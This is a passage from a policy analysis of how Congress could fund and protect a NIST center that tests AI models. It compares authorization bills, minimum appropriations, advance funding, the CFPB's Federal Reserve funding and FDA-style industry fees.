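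This difference in speed comes mostly from the British government's usual control of the House of Commons, which is much harder to copy than a budget procedure. Congress could give the Center a multi-year appropriation, but the president would still need Congress's agreement for the next increase.

The same control would make it easy for a British government to close the AI Security Institute. Congress has preserved NIST's manufacturing partnership against the Trump administration's wishes, but a British minister could probably end a similar program within one budget year. The institute survived a change of governing party in 2024 and a change of prime minister in 2026, but both new governments wanted to keep it.

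## Proposals for more durable funding

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward at least six bills or drafts that would affect the Center. None had become law. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed by then.

Three of the six proposals would authorize a specific sum for the Center.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Authorized for the Center | Status |
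|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Rep. Jay Obernolte (R), with support from both parties | $20 million a year, fiscal 2027–2032 | House Science Committee approved it on June 25 |
| Great American AI Act | Obernolte and Rep. Lori Trahan (D) | $100 million a year, fiscal 2027–2029 | Draft for comment, released June 4 |
| American Leadership in AI Act | Rep. Ted Lieu (D) | $10 million, fiscal 2027 only | Introduced in spring 2026 |

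The first proposal has made the most progress. The committee approved it unanimously, Roll Call reported, but none of the summer's AI bills had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

The Great American AI Act would also override many state AI laws. On the day Obernolte and Trahan released it, a Democratic group, the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, declined to support it, saying it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Putting the Center into a large bill can therefore expose its funding to disputes unrelated to testing.

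### A founding statute

A founding statute would stop NIST from closing the Center on its own authority. In *Lincoln v. Vigil*, the Indian Health Service could close its children's program partly because no law required the program. Under the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce "shall establish" the Center, and its director "shall carry out" a list of duties that includes testing American and foreign models.

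NIST could still run the Center with very few people, since the bill sets no minimum staff or budget. Lieu's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) is even weaker. It would require NIST to establish the Center only "subject to the availability of appropriations", and it lists activities that the Center's work "may include", so a single small project might be enough to comply.

Some of the less prominent clauses in the committee's bill could help more than the one establishing the Center. One would require the Secretary to report the Center's budget to the House and Senate science committees every year. An official figure would make it harder for NIST to argue that the Center is only part of a larger AI program.

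The bill would also let the Secretary hire up to 15 experts at salaries as high as the vice president's, about $290,000. The highest salary in NIST's plan for the Center is $169,279. The higher salaries would narrow the pay gap with AI companies, though paying all 15 experts the maximum would cost about $1.8 million a year more than paying them NIST's top rate. Obernolte proposed an amendment to remove the limit of 15 but withdrew it because he did not yet know the right number.

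The bill would not end the halt in published results, because it says the director "may" publish evaluations but does not require it, and the director could not release information from a developer without the developer's consent. The director would also gain a place in White House discussions of AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. That would formalize some of the Center's contact with the White House, but the bill would not bar political officials from changing the Center's findings. Lieu's bill offers somewhat more protection, because it would apply NIST's scientific integrity policies to the Center and let staff report violations anonymously.

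Both bills would expire, the committee's after five years and Lieu's after six. The Center could probably continue afterwards under NIST's general statute, as it does now, but an administration that wanted to close it could cite the expiry date as evidence that Congress had meant the Center to be temporary.

The committee's bill also lets the Secretary of Commerce study whether to move the Center out of NIST, either to another Commerce agency or into a new agency of its own within the department, and recommend new powers and funding for it. The study is optional and has no deadline. Under either option, the Center would stay in the Commerce Department under the same Secretary. A separate agency would be more likely to get its own appropriation, but Congress can give the Center a separate appropriation without moving it.

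### Why an authorized $100 million provides no money

If Congress enacted the $100 million authorization, NIST would still need an appropriation before it could spend any of that money. An authorization lets Congress consider an appropriation of that size, and the appropriations committees can then provide $100 million, $10 million or nothing.

Those committees also work within a total for the whole Commerce, Justice and science bill, so an authorization for the Center does not give them more to spend. If they left NIST's laboratory funding at $843.9 million and told NIST to spend $100 million of it on the Center, the other laboratories would lose $89 million, or 10.7% of their 2026 funding. If they also cut laboratory funding to the lower total in the House bill, the other laboratories would lose almost a quarter.

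Authorizing a budget does not guarantee that Congress will fund it. In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress authorized rising budgets for NIST's laboratories through fiscal 2027, but it cut their funding in 2024.

An authorized amount can still influence the negotiations, because appropriators can see that another committee has considered the program and thinks it deserves the money. It could also hurt the Center, because the committee bill's $20 million is below the $27 million or $28 million that the president requested for 2027. Brian Babin, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, said he supported a higher figure and would work with the sponsors on it.

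A founding law could better protect the Center's funding if it set a minimum, for example by requiring NIST to spend on the Center at least $20 million of whatever it receives for its laboratories. GAO has treated such minimums as binding on an agency with a lump-sum appropriation when the appropriations act did not override them. Neither the committee's bill nor Lieu's sets a minimum.

### Bills that would give the Center a bigger job

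The other three proposals are mainly about regulating AI companies. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Six sponsors from both parties introduced the original version in July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Obernolte led that version but has not joined the revised one. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Its sponsors published an outline on November 19 and a discussion draft on December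 2.

The public debate over these bills has focused on powers, with little attention to budgets. Hashim and colleagues compare the three bills' rules but give no funding figure for any of them, and the sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), gives none for the SAFE AI Act. Any figure in a bill would only be another authorization unless the bill itself appropriated the money, which few regulatory bills do. The civil penalties in the SAFE AI Act would not supply the money either, since fines go to the Treasury unless a law lets the agency keep them.

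The SAFE AI Act would probably need the most federal staff. If the Center placed four evaluators at each of the five companies whose models it can test, the 20 evaluators would cost about $5 million to $6 million a year, or roughly half its current budget. The MONITOR and FRONTIER acts would leave more testing to independent organizations, but the government would still have to check their work.

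Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. Hashim and colleagues consider this much too slow, given the pace of AI development. The delay would at least give appropriators one budget cycle to fund the new work. Without that money, the Center would have legal duties it could not carry out, and companies might wait months for decisions the law required them to get.

### A minimum or a separate account

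The simplest way to protect the Center's budget is a phrase in the appropriations act, such as "of which not less than $11,000,000 shall be for" the Center. NIST could then add to the Center's budget but could not give that $11 million to another laboratory. Unlike the guidance in an explanatory statement, the minimum would normally carry over into a stopgap funding law, including a full-year one.

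A legal minimum for the Center would take money from the other laboratories unless Congress also raised the total. The money could also arrive late, as it did at NIST's manufacturing partnership, whose $175 million has the same kind of legal protection. OMB would probably list the minimum on a separate line in its apportionments, which would make it easier to hold back money for the Center alone.

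A separate account would protect the Center's funding more strongly. NIST could not use the money to cover a shortage elsewhere, and GAO could identify an impoundment of it much more easily than it can within a lump sum.

But a separate account would make it harder for the Center to grow during the year. NIST can now give it another $2 million with 30 days' notice, whereas the Commerce Department's transfer rule would limit an $11 million account to an extra $1.1 million. The Center might also need more administrative staff of its own, although NIST could continue to handle its payroll and contracts for a fee.

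The account would also be a visible target for an appropriator looking for $10 million, and the Center has fewer supporters in Congress than the manufacturing partnership.

### Money for several years

The Center has no deadline for using its money because NIST's laboratory funds never expire. Supporters of research agencies often ask for multi-year money, but a three-year appropriation would give the Center less time than it has now. However, the Center has no commitment that it will receive more money next year.

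Congress can make the Center's funding more durable with an advance appropriation, which sets aside money in one year's act for a later year. The Department of Veterans Affairs receives most of its medical care budget this way, so its hospitals had their money when other agencies' funding lapsed in 2025. If Congress appropriated $28 million for the Center in each of fiscal 2027, 2028 and 2029, the Center could hire people and sign computing contracts without waiting for each year's budget negotiations.

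A later Congress can take back funding that was approved in advance. The Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which supported American public radio and television stations, used to receive its federal money two years in advance to protect it from political pressure. In July 2025, at President Trump's request, Congress cancelled $1.1 billion that it had already approved for 2026 and 2027, and the corporation announced within days that it would close. The cancellation needed only a simple majority in the Senate because senators could not filibuster it.

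Money provided in advance therefore protects a program well against delay, but does little to protect it if Congress and the president agree to end it. It would suit the Center now, since both seem to want the Center to continue.

### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Congress insulated the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau much more strongly from the yearly budget. The bureau, created in 2010, enforces consumer protection rules for banks and other lenders. Its director requests money from the Federal Reserve, the central bank, up to a maximum set in law. From fiscal 2013 the maximum was 12% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for rising costs. Because the bureau does not need a yearly appropriation, a budget dispute in Congress cannot shut it down.

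Groups representing payday lenders argued that this arrangement violated the Constitution, which lets money leave the Treasury only under an appropriation. The Supreme Court rejected this argument 7–2 in *CFPB v. Community Financial Services Association of America* (2024). Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that an appropriation is a law that identifies a source of public money and authorizes spending it for stated purposes, and that the bureau's founding law met this definition.

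Less than a year later, the bureau had almost stopped working. Russell Vought, the OMB director, became its acting head in February 2025. He ordered employees to halt most of their work and told the Federal Reserve that the bureau would take no money for the next quarter because it had enough in reserve. The administration then tried to lay off roughly 1,500 of the bureau's 1,700 employees, which their union challenged in court. That July, Congress lowered the bureau's funding cap from 12% to 6.5%, a cut of about 46%.

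In November 2025, the administration argued that the Federal Reserve could not lawfully pay the bureau while the Fed was making no profit. A federal judge rejected that argument at the end of December. By then the bureau had spent most of a year fighting over whether it could keep its staff.

The bureau's funding was protected from appropriators, but in 2025 the main threat came from the bureau's own head. The head had to request the money, and a president who wanted a smaller bureau could appoint someone who would not. Similarly, even if the Center could draw $28 million a year from a permanent fund, a hostile Secretary of Commerce could tell its director to draw nothing.

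The protection still helped, because Congress needed a new law to lower the maximum and the bureau's employees could cite in court a statute that listed its duties. But this remedy has limits for an office like the Center, which has no obvious equivalent of the Federal Reserve to fund it and would be asking Congress to give up control over a program that most members barely know.

### Fees from AI companies

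The government already makes drug companies pay much of the cost of reviewing their products. Before 1992, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had too few reviewers and a backlog of applications. In 1992, Congress let the agency charge companies fees, on the understanding that it would hire more reviewers and meet deadlines. The median approval time fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, although it might also have fallen if the extra money had come from another source. By fiscal 2026, the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million.

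Fees of similar size could cover the Center's whole proposed budget. If the five companies with testing agreements split the $28 million equally, each would pay $5.6 million. If Congress linked the fees to the number of models or to companies' revenue, the money would grow with the industry, and the Center could grow without taking funding from other NIST laboratories.

A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States without the FDA's approval, but AI developers can refuse the Center's tests, and a bill for $5.6 million would give them a reason to. Congress would have to charge the fee even to companies that declined a test, or require testing before release, as the MONITOR Act would. Foreign developers of downloadable models are another problem, because a Chinese company has no reason to pay for a report on its model's backdoors. American companies or Congress would have to pay for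 those tests.

The Center is also in a weaker position than the FDA because it has few payers. If one of five companies stopped developing frontier models, the Center would lose a fifth of its fee income, or the other four would have to pay more.

The FDA, too, still depends on Congress, even with drug fees. Congress must renew the fee program every five years, and companies negotiate with the FDA over its review goals before each renewal. Congress must also let the FDA spend the fees in each year's appropriations act, and the FDA can collect them only if its regular appropriation stays above a set level. That last rule stops Congress from simply replacing tax money with industry money, and a fee law for the Center would need a similar one.

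During the 2025 shutdown, the FDA used fees left over from earlier years to keep reviewing drugs, but it could not accept new applications that required a fee. Fees also did not prevent staff cuts. In April 2025, the FDA's parent department laid off about 3,500 FDA employees, though it said drug reviewers were exempt.

Companies may soon pay for outside testing anyway. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House group, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. This costs the Treasury little, but a company that chooses its own auditor can avoid a strict one. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and help fund evaluators, because companies now test their own models or select the vendors who do. A compulsory fee, paid to the government under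 a formula set by law, would avoid much of that problem.

### Protections in the 2027 spending bills

Congress could also limit how OMB and the agencies handle money after it passes a budget. Democratic appropriators proposed strong limits for 2026 but did not get enough Republican votes. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Must Enact Strong Guardrails for 2027 in Spending Bills* (2026), the final laws set deadlines for a few grant programs, required some disclosure of terminated funding, and directed certain agencies to keep enough staff for their legal duties. The think tank, which is critical of the administration, concludes that these measures helped some programs but officials often ignored the ones without enforcement.

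It recommends that the 2027 acts include government-wide limits, enforceable in court, on impoundments, political control of grants, and reorganizations meant to weaken an agency. Supporters of such limits have suggested several tools, some of which would help the Center much more than others.

A binding funding table would probably help the most. Congress already writes tables for some agencies into law by reference, and it could do the same for NIST, with a line for the Center that turns the present guidance into a legal amount. But if that line still said "up to $10,000,000", only the ceiling would be binding.

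Staffing floors would guard against staff cuts, which funding alone does not prevent. Congress had set no floor for the three Homeland Security oversight offices that lost staff in 2025. A requirement for 35 technical employees at the Center would be easy to check, whereas an instruction to keep "sufficient" staff would let the agency choose the number. NIST might still fail to find 35 good candidates, or it might meet the target by transferring people with no experience testing models.

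A deadline for releasing money would help with delays at OMB. If OMB had been required to approve NIST's full-year funding within 30 days of the 2026 act, the laboratories would have had it by February 22, 47 days earlier than they did. Congress could also make the money available automatically if OMB misses the deadline. That would suit the Center better than a right to sue, which hardly anyone could use on its behalf. However, a deadline would not stop NIST from spending the money on something else.

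The Senate's 2027 bills would only partly protect funding. The Stand Up for Science Foundation found that they add reporting and notice requirements, and that much of the detailed language concerns the National Science Foundation. The Senate committee wants that agency to announce funding opportunities on time, and it complains that the administration did not comply with earlier limits on cutting the agency's main divisions. Some of this language is in the committee's report rather than the bill, so it has the same legal weakness as the Center's $10 million.

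### The case against locking the money in

NIST started the Center in 2024 by moving money within its laboratory budget. If Congress had fixed every laboratory's share in a binding table, NIST would have had to wait for a new appropriation. If developers later began releasing models that could design dangerous viruses, the Center might need $5 million for biology tests within weeks, but such a table could leave that money with a laboratory that did not need it until spring.

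Yearly appropriations also give Congress a way to demand information from the Center. Appropriators could make part of next year's money conditional on public summaries of tests that the Center does not currently disclose. They would lose that option if fees or a permanent fund paid for the Center, and the companies paying the fees might not object to the lack of disclosure. Critics of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau similarly argued for years that an agency with so much power over an industry should have to justify its budget to elected members.

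The objection is weaker for the Center than for the bureau, because the Center does not regulate anyone. The objection would become much stronger under the SAFE AI Act, which would let the Center limit how fast companies' models gain new capabilities.

The institute itself may also need to change. The six proposals disagree about whether it should be a small research office or a regulator. Congress might decide that an Energy Department laboratory should run the weapons tests, or that independent auditors should do most of the routine tests. A fixed staff and budget would give managers a reason to defend work that someone else could do better.

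These are good arguments against permanent funding or a detailed division of the Center's budget, but they are much weaker against a modest minimum. A floor of $11 million would be 1.3% of NIST's laboratory funding, and Congress would have to renew it in each regular appropriations act. NIST could still expand the Center quickly when a new risk appeared, but it could no longer shrink the Center quickly, even when that was the right decision.
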